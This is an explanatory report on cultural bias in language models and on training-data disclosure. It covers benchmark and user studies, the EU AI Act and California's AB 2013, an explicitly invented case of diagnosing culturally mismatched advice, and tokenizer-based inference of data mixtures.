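People rarely give chatbots questionnaires, and a chatbot's answers to one may not predict the advice it gives. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) cites a comparison of three ways to elicit a model's values. The results of all three correlated only weakly with the model's behavior in scenarios where those values were at stake. Other researchers therefore test models on tasks that resemble real use.

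In *Camellia*, Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025) extended the method of the Arabic benchmark CAMeL to nine Asian languages. They collected 19,530 names of people, places, dishes and the like, and had four models fill gaps in real social media posts. Even where only a local name made sense, the models assigned a higher probability to the Western name, usually in 30 to 40 per cent of pairs. The figure was only slightly higher for posts without a cultural hint, so the models made little use of the context.

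Qwen did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. But a model from the same Chinese family was the worst at reproducing Chinese answers about God, so a good result with names and dishes is weak evidence about values. The researchers think Qwen may have had more relevant pretraining data, but they could not check because none of the four developers discloses its data. They instead examined each model's vocabulary of word pieces, which its developer derives from a sample of text. Models with more pieces in a language's script tended to do better in that language.

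The models also had to pick out names from longer passages. In most of the Asian languages, they did better with local names than with Western ones, the reverse of the Arabic result. The gaps often reached 10 to 20 percentage points, but with the same passages in English, most were below 5 points, much as Naous and Xu had found for Arabic.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested conduct more directly with their taarof scenes, in which the model had to reply to someone in a social situation. The native speakers' score is a fairer standard for the models than 100 per cent. A generic test of good manners would have missed Llama 3's failure.

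Stories are harder to score because there is no single correct one. Rathore asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini for 54 short stories in three Indian traditions: a Rajasthani epic about the hero Pabuji, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. A program turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. On average, the stories were closer to authentic texts from their own tradition than to those from the other two. But the averages for different traditions were also fairly close to each other, at 0.52 to 0.66, which Rathore interprets as partial homogenisation.

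That reading is tentative, because it is hard to say whether 0.6 is high without an equivalent figure for the authentic texts, which the study does not give. Stories in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali were 0.11 to 0.27 less similar to the authentic texts than stories in English. However, the authentic texts were English translations, so the other stories may have scored lower because they were not in English.

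TALES, a larger study that Rathore cites, instead had 108 annotators from 71 regions of India read 540 stories written by language models. They found at least one misrepresentation in 88 per cent of the stories. That figure counts stories with any error, so it does not measure how serious the errors were. When asked directly about the same cultural content, the models answered about 77 per cent of questions correctly in English and 60 per cent in Indian languages, so much of the problem was a failure to use what they had learned.

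### Measured effects on writers

All these tests examine what models produce. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment on how users are affected, with 60 people from India and 58 from the United States. Each participant wrote four short texts in English, three about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept or ignore them.

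The suggestions made both groups more productive, but Americans gained more. The suggestions also made the Indian participants' texts more like the Americans'. Rathore reports that the similarity between the two groups' texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Both content and style changed, with content showing, for example, a preference for Western foods. With suggestions, Indian participants tended to describe their own food and festivals as an outsider might.

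Any shared source of suggestions would probably make two groups write more alike. But most of the convergence came from Indian texts becoming more like American ones, while American texts hardly shifted towards Indian ones, which points to a cultural lean. Participants were randomly assigned to see suggestions or not, so the suggestions are a more likely cause than a prior difference between the writers. However, the experiment was small, with only 24 Indian participants writing without suggestions, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

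The smaller gain in productivity put the Indian participants at a measured disadvantage. The change in style was also measured, but whether it is a harm depends partly on what the writers wanted. Someone writing to an American employer might welcome it, while someone describing Diwali to relatives might not. The texts also do not show that anyone's own tastes or values changed. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which writing with an opinionated model moved people's views towards the model's. An effect on norms is therefore plausible, but detecting a lasting one would take longer studies.

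### Harm inferred from answers

Some of the clearest evidence of AI advice that follows the wrong country's rules comes from medicine. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3, the French model Mistral Large and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on 30 fictitious cases in which American medical imaging guidelines conflicted with French, British, Canadian or Europe-wide ones.

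When the prompt named no guideline, each model followed the American one in 27 of the 30 cases, and still did so in 24 to 26 when the cases were in French. A question in English with no location leaves the choice of guideline open, so an American answer is not clearly a mistake. More worryingly, the models often failed when the researchers told them which guideline to use, answering correctly in 77 to 87 per cent of cases for American guidelines but in only 30 to 37 per cent for the others.

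Attaching the guideline itself raised the second figure to between 80 and 90 per cent. The models seemed able to apply the rules once they had them, so much of the failure probably came from missing knowledge rather than a wrong guess about the user's location. Deployers could fix that by supplying local guidelines. Web search also helped, but less consistently. MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model that Google released in January 2026, did worse than the general models. In English, it correctly followed a named non-American guideline in 1 of 30 cases.

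The researchers blame the dominance of American sources in the training data, which they could not inspect. The similar results for American, French and Chinese models fit that explanation, since all three developers probably drew on much the same medical literature. The similarity is also another reason not to infer a model's defaults from its country of origin.

A chatbot's wrong answer could harm a patient, because hospitals organise care around a particular method. For a suspected stroke, American protocols favour a rapid CT scan, while French ones emphasise early MRI. But the study measured only wrong answers, so it cannot show how often one would change a patient's care. A doctor might notice the error or never ask a chatbot at all.

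A bilingual user could also get different mental health advice by switching languages. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* found that, in English, models judged the same symptoms of depression as more severe than in Chinese and recommended a therapist more often. It is not obvious which advice is better. Earlier research had found a similar difference in people, so the models may be reproducing a real cultural difference, which could suit some users but leave others without help they need.

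A model can also misrepresent some groups within a country more than others. *Implicit bias in digital health* found that models reproduced attitudes to health more accurately for internet users and for people with more education and higher incomes. A health agency that used a model in place of a survey could overlook the people it most needed to reach. That harm is again an inference, because the study compared the models' answers with real attitudes and did not follow an agency's decisions.

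Caste is another source of bias that tests designed for the United States usually omit. IndiBias, a benchmark in English and Hindi that Rathore describes, found caste and religious stereotypes in ten language models. The amount of stereotyping varied between models and was not consistently lower in either language. These results do not measure how often a model treats a job applicant or a borrower worse because of caste, which would require testing those decisions.

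The legal examples are more scattered. A user who relied on Kimi's answer about Chinese protest rules, or on the American answers that Mor-Lan and colleagues recorded, could break a local law or miss a tax deadline, but neither study followed users to see whether this happened.

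## What developers disclose and what the law requires

Researchers who find a mismatch often suspect the training data but cannot check it. How much outsiders can learn about the data depends partly on what developers choose to publish and partly on two new laws, one in the European Union and one in California.

### What companies choose to disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which American university researchers have compiled since 2023, measures how much companies disclose about their main models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked 13 companies against 100 indicators for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which was still the latest edition in July 2026. Each indicator is a specific piece of information, such as the name of the company's web crawler, and a company earns one point for each piece it discloses. The average score was about 41, down from 58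 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Of the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba scored 26 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

The drop from 58 to 41 probably overstates how much more secretive companies became. The researchers made several indicators stricter and kept only nine unchanged. Companies that report on themselves also tend to score higher, and only seven of the 23 companies contacted agreed to do so, compared with 14 of 19 the year before. But some companies did stop publishing information they had disclosed earlier.

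For cultural norms, a few indicators matter more than the total score, including the one on the mix of languages in the training text. At most two of the 13 companies disclosed that mix. IBM earned all five points for describing the properties of its data, and Writer, an American company that sells to businesses, earned two, one of them for size. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned one point, for stating the size of their data, and the other eight earned none. No indicator covers the countries the text comes from, so a company could score 100 without disclosing how much of its English text comes from India.

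Another indicator gives a company a point for disclosing how it pays the people who write or rate training examples, where they live and what protections they have. IBM earned the point and, judging by its other scores, so did the Israeli company AI21 Labs. OpenAI earned one of the 12 points for disclosing how it acquires data, and xAI, Mistral and Midjourney earned none. For most widely used models, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the people who rated answers about arranged marriage, for example, lived in Ohio, Nairobi or Manila.

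Companies were more open about which other models theirs derived from, including any teacher model used in distillation. Seven of the 13 disclosed this, among them Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Anthropic. Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Mistral, xAI and Midjourney did not.

Companies that publish a model's weights are not necessarily open about its training data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta publish weights, and many other companies build on their models, but all three ranked in the bottom half of the index.

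IBM discloses the mix of data used to train its Granite 4.1 models, and Kili Technology, a company that sells data-labelling services, summarises the figures. The first phase of pretraining used 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), of which about 59 per cent came from Common Crawl, 20 per cent was computer code and 2 per cent was labelled "multilingual". Over the first three phases, the multilingual category made up about 350 billion of 14 trillion tokens, or 2.5 per cent. A bank in Jakarta could infer that IBM had added little text specifically to cover Indonesian, although the Common Crawl portion might contain some. The bank could not tell which countries the English text came from. IBM also says, in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, that it does not train Granite on prompts from customers of its watsonx platform, which rules out one other source of norms.

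### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement applies to any such model on the EU market, including open-weight ones, and the summary must cover every stage from pretraining to post-training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the required form. One of its stated aims is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of the model's data, so that they can protect "language and cultural diversity". But the Commission does not require developers to disclose "the exact mix and composition of data sources", which such a company would most need.

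The table goes through the form and sets out what each part could reveal about the places a model's norms come from.

| Part of the form | What the developer must provide | What this could reveal about place |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One of three broad ranges each for text, images, audio and video | Nothing |
| Languages | A description of the languages covered, especially the EU's official ones | Which languages the data include, but not their shares |
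| Other characteristics | National, regional or demographic features, under certain conditions | Potentially a great deal |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones and a general description of the rest | The origin of the text, if outsiders can inspect the named datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | Nothing |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Mainly languages |
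| The developer's own crawling | A description of the content, including its geography, and a list of the largest sites | More than any other part |
| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which services | Nothing about where the users live |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that produced it | Which other models may have passed on norms |
| Other sources, such as human raters | A description | Where raters live, only if the developer volunteers it |
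| Processing | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Nothing about quality filters |

The field for "other characteristics" comes closest to the subject, since it mentions "national/regional or demographic specificities" of the data. But developers have to fill it in only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to report. Al Ghussin and colleagues could assign a region to only about a quarter of the web documents they studied, so a developer could truthfully reply that it doesn't know. The description of crawled content has no such condition, but it covers only pages that the developer, or someone acting on its behalf, crawled.

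The list of sites could be more useful, because outsiders could count the domains' country endings and look up where the newspapers and forums are based. A large developer has to rank all the domains it crawled by how much content it took from each and name the top 10 per cent, so one that had crawled 2 million domains would name 200,000. Small and medium-sized companies have to name only the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

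The list would still not show how much text each site supplied, and it would leave out 1.8 million domains, probably including most small local sites. It also omits subdomains, so the Arabic and English editions of Wikipedia would both appear as wikipedia.org. Pages from Common Crawl do not count towards the list, because the form treats Common Crawl as a public dataset. The developer has to name the dataset and, if it used only part, describe in general terms how it chose that part.

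Developers have to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its type that they used. For a developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. A preference dataset such as UltraFeedback, with some 60,000 prompts, is far too small to reach it. Developers can therefore use small post-training datasets that shape a model's advice without naming them.

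For licensed data, the developer ticks a box and states the type of media. The Commission asks for so little because the copyright owners signed the licences and already know about them. This makes sense for copyright but not for culture. A school in Senegal is not a party to the licences, so it has no way to find out whether a developer licensed the archives of French newspapers, Senegalese ones or both.

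The rules on synthetic data are stricter. A developer that trains a model on another model's outputs or feedback must name the other model if it is on the market, and link to its summary if there is one. This could reveal a good deal of borrowing between models that users cannot see today. However, the rule covers only data generated by or for the developer. It would not cover the web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models that DeepSeek said it had collected. Developers report public datasets written by another model in the public datasets section, where they do not have to name small ones.

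A company that modifies someone else's model may legally count as the provider of a new one. It then has to report only the data it added, but must name the original model and link to its summary if one is available. If Zetrix offered NurAI in the EU and had changed DeepSeek's model enough to count as the provider of a new one, it would have to name DeepSeek's model. Companies that make smaller changes, or only add instructions or documents when the model is in use, have no such duty.

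The linked summary may also not exist yet, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Several of the products Colville and colleagues tested are built on Qwen2.5 or DeepSeek V3, which both date from 2024.

For cultural norms, the form's biggest omission is data selection. The section on processing expressly excludes the ways developers select data to make a model more capable, including quality filters. The form also has no question about the instructions that raters receive.

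The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them. But the Commission does not plan to check whether a developer trained a model on any particular work.

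### What developers have published in the EU

At first, few developers complied. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. They graded each one on 242 criteria for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it). In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), they report that the summary for Apertus, the open Swiss model, received straight A's. Hugging Face's SmolLM also passed, and only the summary for Microsoft's Phi failed.

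The leading developers had published no summaries by then. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only very brief descriptions of training data in the documents that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released with new models. In July 2026, according to the blogger Maynard, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI still had not used the Commission's form. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 are dated 29 and 30 July, days before enforcement began.

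Blankvoort and Pandit's group at Trinity College Dublin counted 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80. The table shows the grades, on a scale from A+ to F, for one model from each of the main developers, with Apertus for comparison.

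| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Tencent (China) | Hy3 | C+ | C |
| MiniMax (China) | M3 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| ByteDance (China) | Seed 2.0 Pro | C | D+ |
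| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The grades mainly reflect how well a summary helps people exercise legal rights, such as copyright, so they only roughly indicate what it reveals about culture. The grades of Chinese and American developers overlap, although in August the lab found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax.

The lab lists no summary from Alibaba or Moonshot AI. It also does not include their models among the 46 that it believes need a summary but lack one, so it is unclear whether it thinks the duty applies to them. The lack of a summary matters most for Alibaba, because so many companies build on Qwen. A company that offers a modified Qwen model in the EU may have to name Qwen, but its customers would find no summary of Qwen's training data.

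The 46 models include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and IBM's Granite 4.2. The count is preliminary, and some of these models may not need their own summary, since one summary can cover several models with the same training content. IBM's inclusion is still surprising, given its score of 95 on the Transparency Index. Evidently, a company can disclose a lot about its data and still not publish the summary the EU requires, or at least not where researchers can find it.

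OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that a developer can complete a disclosure form and still reveal little. OpenAI describes the languages as "multilingual, with strong English coverage" and reports "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages, but it gives no percentages and names no language except English. Under other characteristics, it writes that the corpus "aims to provide broad topical, geographic, linguistic, and format coverage", but it doesn't say whether the corpus achieves this.

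OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, but does not give the dates of the archives it used. It lists types of site rather than domains, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", and does not name the regions. In 2020, by contrast, it published the share of GPT-3's training text that came from each main source.

The section on synthetic data is more informative. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources, so GPT-6 Astra may have inherited some of their habits. OpenAI also used specialised models, some from other companies, to produce examples where training data are scarce, including in some languages. Speakers of those languages may therefore get answers shaped by text that no speaker of their language wrote. OpenAI does not name those models or languages. It says experienced professionals helped create data about office work, but not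 where they live.

OpenAI is not unusual in this. In August, the AI Accountability Lab reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form requires it, and that most of those using Common Crawl did not say which version. Some statements committed the developer to nothing. Microsoft, for example, said that it "may" take certain steps to filter out illegal content. According to the lab's current page, the Commission's AI Office is investigating compliance. If the office insists on the list of domains, outsiders would get their first systematic view of where the leading developers' own crawlers collect text.

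### California's law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used. The law took effect in January 2026, and it lists twelve points that the summary must include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the purpose of the AI system
- the number of data points, for which a range is enough
- the types of data points
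- whether copyright, trademarks or patents protect any of the data
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they contain personal information
- whether they contain aggregate information about consumers
- whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and why
- when the data were collected
- when the developer first used the datasets
- whether the system uses synthetic data

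None of the twelve points covers geography or language. The one on sources or owners comes closest, because the name of a national newspaper or archive implies a country, but "publicly available web pages" does not. The law goes further than the EU's form in one respect, because its point about cleaning and processing could cover quality filters. But a developer could satisfy that point by stating that it filtered pages to improve quality, without disclosing whether the filter discarded more Kenyan pages than British ones.

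*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok was trained on their drawings. A training data summary might say where a dataset came from and when it was collected, but California's law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. Tracing the origin of a piece of family advice is even harder, because the user has no particular work to look for.

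xAI has sued to stop the law, arguing that it would force the company to give up trade secrets and would violate its right to free speech. A federal judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues. On 18 November 2026, the company asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse that refusal, and by 28 November the court had not published a decision. The appeal concerns only a temporary block, so it may not settle whether the law is constitutional.

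### Why developers keep their data secret

Lawmakers have accepted trade secrecy more readily than any other reason for withholding details of training data. Developers run costly experiments to find out which sources to include and how heavily to weight them, and a competitor who knew the results could copy them without paying for the experiments. The European Commission designed its disclosure form to keep the details of data curation confidential, including the proportions and filters that outsiders would need to explain a mismatch.

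Copyright gives developers a reason to hide their sources, because the copyright holders might sue. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright lawsuit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the continuing lawsuits discourage companies from being open about training data. Reddit has also sued Anthropic for allegedly copying users' comments to train Claude. The AI Accountability Lab found no information about crawled sites in Anthropic's summary, and no mention of data sources involved in lawsuits in other developers' summaries.

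According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic and Google have also cited security to justify withholding information on some indicators, though both describe how they protect their models' weights from theft. The most plausible security argument for withholding information about training data is that a list of crawled sites would show attackers where to plant text that corrupts a model. This might justify keeping some site names secret, but it is hard to see how an attacker could exploit knowing what share of the text is in Swahili.

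Other reasons for not disclosing are more mundane. One company that declined to take part in the Transparency Index told the researchers that its team was too busy, and another said that it did not see itself as an AI developer. Some developers may also lack the information. The EU lets developers of older models leave gaps in a summary if they explain why the missing details are unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve.

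These pressures do not fully explain the differences between companies. IBM faces the same copyright law as OpenAI, yet it earned all 34 points for describing the resources behind its model, including data and computing power, while OpenAI earned at most three. Wan and colleagues therefore regard secrecy as largely a company's own choice. But companies also differ in what they would gain or lose by disclosing. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may want assurances about training data before they build on a model, and companies of that type earned about five times as many of these points as the others. The Swiss team behind Apertus, which set out to build an open model, showed that detailed disclosure is feasible, but OpenAI and Google could still lose a lot by it.

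The reasons for secrecy are weakest for some of the information that matters most for cultural norms. The share of text in each language, or from each country where the developer knows it, identifies no work or website, so publishing it gives copyright owners little to sue over. It might help competitors slightly, but Meta published the language shares for Llama 2, and IBM has published the main proportions for Granite. Naming the countries where raters live would reveal almost nothing about the corpus. The public value of disclosure conflicts much more with the developer's legal risk in the case of the list of crawled domains, because outsiders could use it to see which countries' websites a model learned from, and publishers could use it to identify developers to sue.

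## Diagnosing a mismatch without seeing the data

Because developers disclose so little, a company that notices a mismatch usually has to infer the cause from the model's answers. In an invented example, a health company in Jakarta offers a counselling assistant built on an open-weight American model. Its staff notice that it keeps advising adults to put their independence before their duty to their families. One user, aged 31, has a job offer in Singapore, but her father has had a stroke and her parents expect her to stay in Surabaya and help. The assistant tells her to take the job and "set healthy boundaries".

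The staff write 40 messages of this kind and send each one ten times, because a single reply may be a fluke. For 36 of the 40, most replies put independence first. These figures, like all the company's later results, are invented. There are at least seven possible explanations, and several could be true at once:

- The corpus contained too little about Indonesian family duty for the model to learn the norm.
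- The model learned the norm but does not apply it unasked.
- The example answers or raters in post-training favoured independence.
- The developer wrote a rule, such as "respect the user's autonomy", and trained the model to follow it.
- The company's own system prompt pushes the model towards independence.
- The product translates messages into English and replies back into Indonesian, and the meaning changes on the way.
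- The advice is reasonable, and the staff were wrong to call it a mismatch.

### Is the advice wrong?

The company should test the last explanation first, because if it is true there is nothing to fix. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), a page in an international catalogue of household surveys, reports how 3,200 Indonesians answered in 2018 when asked whether children have a duty to care for an ill parent. Of these, 31.4 per cent agreed strongly, 58.7 per cent agreed and fewer than 8 per cent disagreed. STRiDE, a research project on dementia care, describes Indonesian carers who explain their role with words such as "obligation" and "calling".

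This supports the staff's suspicion but does not prove it. Someone can accept the duty and still think a daughter may fulfil it by working in Singapore and paying for a nurse. The company therefore needs local people to judge the actual replies, and it should expect them to disagree. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States about situations in which a local custom conflicts with a personal preference. People agreed least when the situation was set in their own country. Models could not replace the raters because they were poor at identifying which situations divided people, with a best correlation of 0.24.

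Raters from one part of Indonesia would not be enough either. *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* (Kartiyasa, Cao and Li, 2026) puts the number of ethnic groups in the country at 600 to 1,200, depending on the classification. *IndoCulture* (Mahendra, Baldwin and colleagues, 2024) tested models on customs in eleven provinces and found that the models generally did better on some provinces, such as Bali and West Java, than on others.

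The company recruits Javanese, Minangkabau, Batak and Balinese raters of different ages, from cities and villages. It mixes the assistant's replies with replies by Indonesian counsellors, all unlabelled. Like Borah and colleagues, it asks each rater separately what they would do themselves and what people around them would consider proper. For 28 of the 36 messages, most raters in every group find the assistant's advice unsuitable. For five messages, such as one where a son wants to leave a violent father, they defend it. For the other three, the groups disagree. The company continues with the 28.

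### Changing one thing at a time

The system prompt is the easiest possible cause to check, because the company wrote it. It tells the assistant to "build users' confidence in their own choices", which could well tilt the advice. But without it, 27 of the 28 messages still get independence-first advice. That would not be surprising in a real model. In Jeripity Venkata's study, which used no system prompt, another model scored the replies about 4.6 out of 5 on average for promoting personal autonomy. The study covered ten countries, but not Indonesia. A company that rents a closed model can remove only its own instructions, and the developer or a supplier may have added others.

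To test the translation step, the company sends the Indonesian messages straight to the model. The Indonesian word *berbakti*, for example, means to be devoted and dutiful to one's parents. If the translation program renders it as "obey", the translated message describes a controlling family instead of a loving one. In the invented case, sending the Indonesian directly makes little difference, and 26 messages still get the same advice. The company should also try everyday language, since few people write to a counsellor in formal Indonesian. *COPAL-ID* (Wibowo, Fuadi and colleagues, 2023) provides reasoning questions in both standard Indonesian and the Jakartan variety used in daily conversation, and could guide such a test.

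Next, the company adds "I live in Indonesia" to each message, in Indonesian and in English, because language and country can have separate effects. In Jeripity Venkata's study, when the same country was named, Claude's advice was slightly less individualist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was slightly more so. Naming the country in a local-language message lowered the average individualism score from 3.94 to 3.74, where 3 is balanced. The score fell from 4.05 to 3.52 for Mexico but rose from 4.10 to 4.27 for Brazil, so the company can't rely on results from other countries.

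In the company's own test, naming Indonesia changes the advice for 9 of the 28 messages, which is good evidence that the model has learned something about the norm and needs a cue to apply it. A large change would not necessarily be an improvement, though. When Borah and colleagues made models choose between a custom and a personal preference, GPT-5.4-mini, Llama and Qwen chose the custom more often than people did. The forced choice may explain why this differs from Jeripity Venkata's result, but the company should still check whether the new advice defers too much to families.

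The company can also ask the model factually about the norm, with a question like "What do most Indonesians think adult children owe an ill parent?" The model describes the duty correctly, so the norm is probably not missing altogether. But a general statement is not enough to advise someone, and the model does much worse on detailed questions written by local counsellors, such as how siblings usually divide the costs and the care.

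If a model lacks local details, giving it local documents should help. Kartiyasa and colleagues collected 21,374 articles from 151 Indonesian social science journals and used a model to extract about 102,000 passages of cultural facts. They then gave seven models the 20 most relevant passages for each question in Mahendra and colleagues' benchmark. Accuracy rose for all seven, by 3.4 to 10.3 percentage points, and the best model rose from 75.4 to 79.3 per cent. The prompts already named the province, so the gain probably came from the content of the passages and not just from a reminder that the question was about Indonesia. However, the benchmark tests what models know and not the advice they give.

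The company needs a similar control, because any Indonesian document is also a cue. It first adds articles about Indonesian railways to the prompts that name the country, and nothing changes. When it adds articles about family care instead, the advice changes for another 10 messages, leaving 9 of the 28 unchanged. The family care articles may have supplied missing details, or they may have been a stronger cue to apply what the model had already learned. Clearer questions can also expose missing knowledge. *What Users Leave Unsaid* reports that after researchers rewrote vague Korean questions about pictures to make them explicit, missing cultural knowledge accounted for 19.0 per cent of the remaining errors, up from 12.7 per cent before.

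### Comparing the base and tuned versions

Because the weights are open, the company can also compare the model before and after post-training. The base version cannot hold a conversation, so the staff write the opening of a counsellor's letter for each message and let both versions finish it. The base version puts independence first in 12 letters and the tuned version in 25. Post-training seems to have strengthened the preference for independence, and the base version evidently learned enough to write letters that put something else first.

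The direction of such a change is hard to predict. Borah and colleagues found that instruction tuning moved Llama towards personal preferences and Mistral towards cultural norms. Results from one model are also weak evidence about others. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen2.5 and calls the result preliminary evidence about that model family alone.

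Some developers publish versions of a model saved between training stages, which narrows the search further. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) uses four versions of one model: the base version and those saved after training on example answers, preference training and reinforcement learning. It concludes that post-training erases differences between countries in the models' survey answers. With such a series, the company could see at which stage the lean towards independence grew, but not what in that stage caused it.

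The table shows which causes each result weakens. These causes aren't ruled out, because a cause that explains none of the 28 messages on its own may still contribute to some of them.

| Result in the invented case | Explanations it weakens | Pairs it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Most raters in every group reject the advice | Reasonable answer wrongly judged a mismatch | Any two of the other six |
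| Removing the system prompt changes little | System prompt | Post-training preference and written rule |
| Using Indonesian without translation changes little | Translation step | Missing norm and unapplied norm |
| Naming Indonesia changes the advice for 9 messages | Missing norm, for those 9 | Unapplied norm and a post-training preference that yields to a cue |
| The model states the norm correctly as a fact | Missing norm, but not missing details | Unapplied norm and post-training preference |
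| Articles on family care change another 10 | A rule or preference that no prompt can override, for those 10 | Missing details and a norm that needs a stronger cue |
| The base version favours independence less often than the tuned one | Missing norm; a lean due to pretraining alone | Post-training preference and written rule |

No test in the table separates the effect of a written rule from that of raters' preferences, because both shape the same weights through the same training. A published rulebook helps only a little. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Anthropic's written principles, which include individual autonomy, may explain Claude's lean, but GPT-5.4, from a different company, leaned almost exactly as far.

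### What a tokenizer reveals

Outsiders can also look for traces of the data, for example in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Even developers of closed models often publish it so that customers can estimate what a query will cost. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a tokenizer can reveal the proportions of the languages in the text used to build it.

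Most developers build tokenizers by byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single bytes, which for English are single letters, and finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text. It joins that pair into a new token, then repeats the process tens of thousands of times. The finished tokenizer contains the list of these merges in order. Number 52 in GPT-4o's list is a semicolon followed by a line break. That must have been the most common pair in the text at that point, which is a sign that the text included a great deal of computer code.

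To turn the order into proportions, Hayase and colleagues took sample text in each language and repeated the merges on it. At every step, the pair that the tokenizer merged must have been at least as common in the hidden mixture as any other pair:

Σ_i α_i c_i(m) ≥ Σ_i α_i c_i(p) for every other pair p

Here α_i is the unknown share of language i, c_i(p) is how often pair p occurs in the sample of that language at that step, and m is the merged pair. Suppose a text contains only English and Indonesian, and three pairs occur at these made-up rates per 1,000 letters.

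| Pair | English | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|
| th | 30 | 0 |
| ng | 10 | 25 |
| er | 20 | 12 |

If e is the share of English and the tokenizer merged "th" first, then 30e must be at least 10e + 25(1 − e), so English makes up at least 55.6 per cent. If it merged "ng" next, ahead of "er", then 10e + 25(1 − e) must be at least 20e + 12(1 − e), so English makes up at most 56.5 per cent. These two merges narrow the English share to a range of about one percentage point, if we ignore the small changes that each merge makes to later counts.

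With real tokenizers, the samples never match the hidden text exactly, so some of the inequalities conflict. The researchers therefore penalized violations and had a program find the shares with the lowest total penalty. They tested the method on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures. With ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points. When the samples came from Wikipedia but the tokenizer's text came from the general web, the error rose to about 1.7 points.

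The researchers then applied the method to commercial tokenizers. They estimated that text in languages other than English made up 3 per cent of the data behind GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 39 per cent of the data behind GPT-4o's, including 1.6 per cent Arabic and 1.4 per cent Hindi. These figures are far more specific than OpenAI's phrase "strong English coverage", but they describe the tokenizer's data, and the model itself may be trained on a different mixture. For example, they estimated that books made up 23 per cent of the data behind the first Llama tokenizer, whereas Meta reported 4.5 per cent for the model's pretraining. Developers also reuse tokenizers. Llama 3's begins with 100,000 merges copied from GPT-3.5's, so most of its list reflects OpenAI's choices rather than Meta's. The method cannot be used where the developer keeps the tokenizer closed, as Anthropic did from Claude 3, and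 it is less accurate if the hidden text includes languages that the researchers left out.

A newer paper, *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), estimates the frequency of single tokens. It uses the fact that tokens created earlier tend to be more common, in a pattern that is similar across languages and subjects. In the best case, the estimates were off by 3 per cent of the true value. If *keluarga*, the Indonesian word for family, is a single token, the Jakarta company could estimate how often it occurred in the training data, but would not learn what the texts advised people to do about their families.

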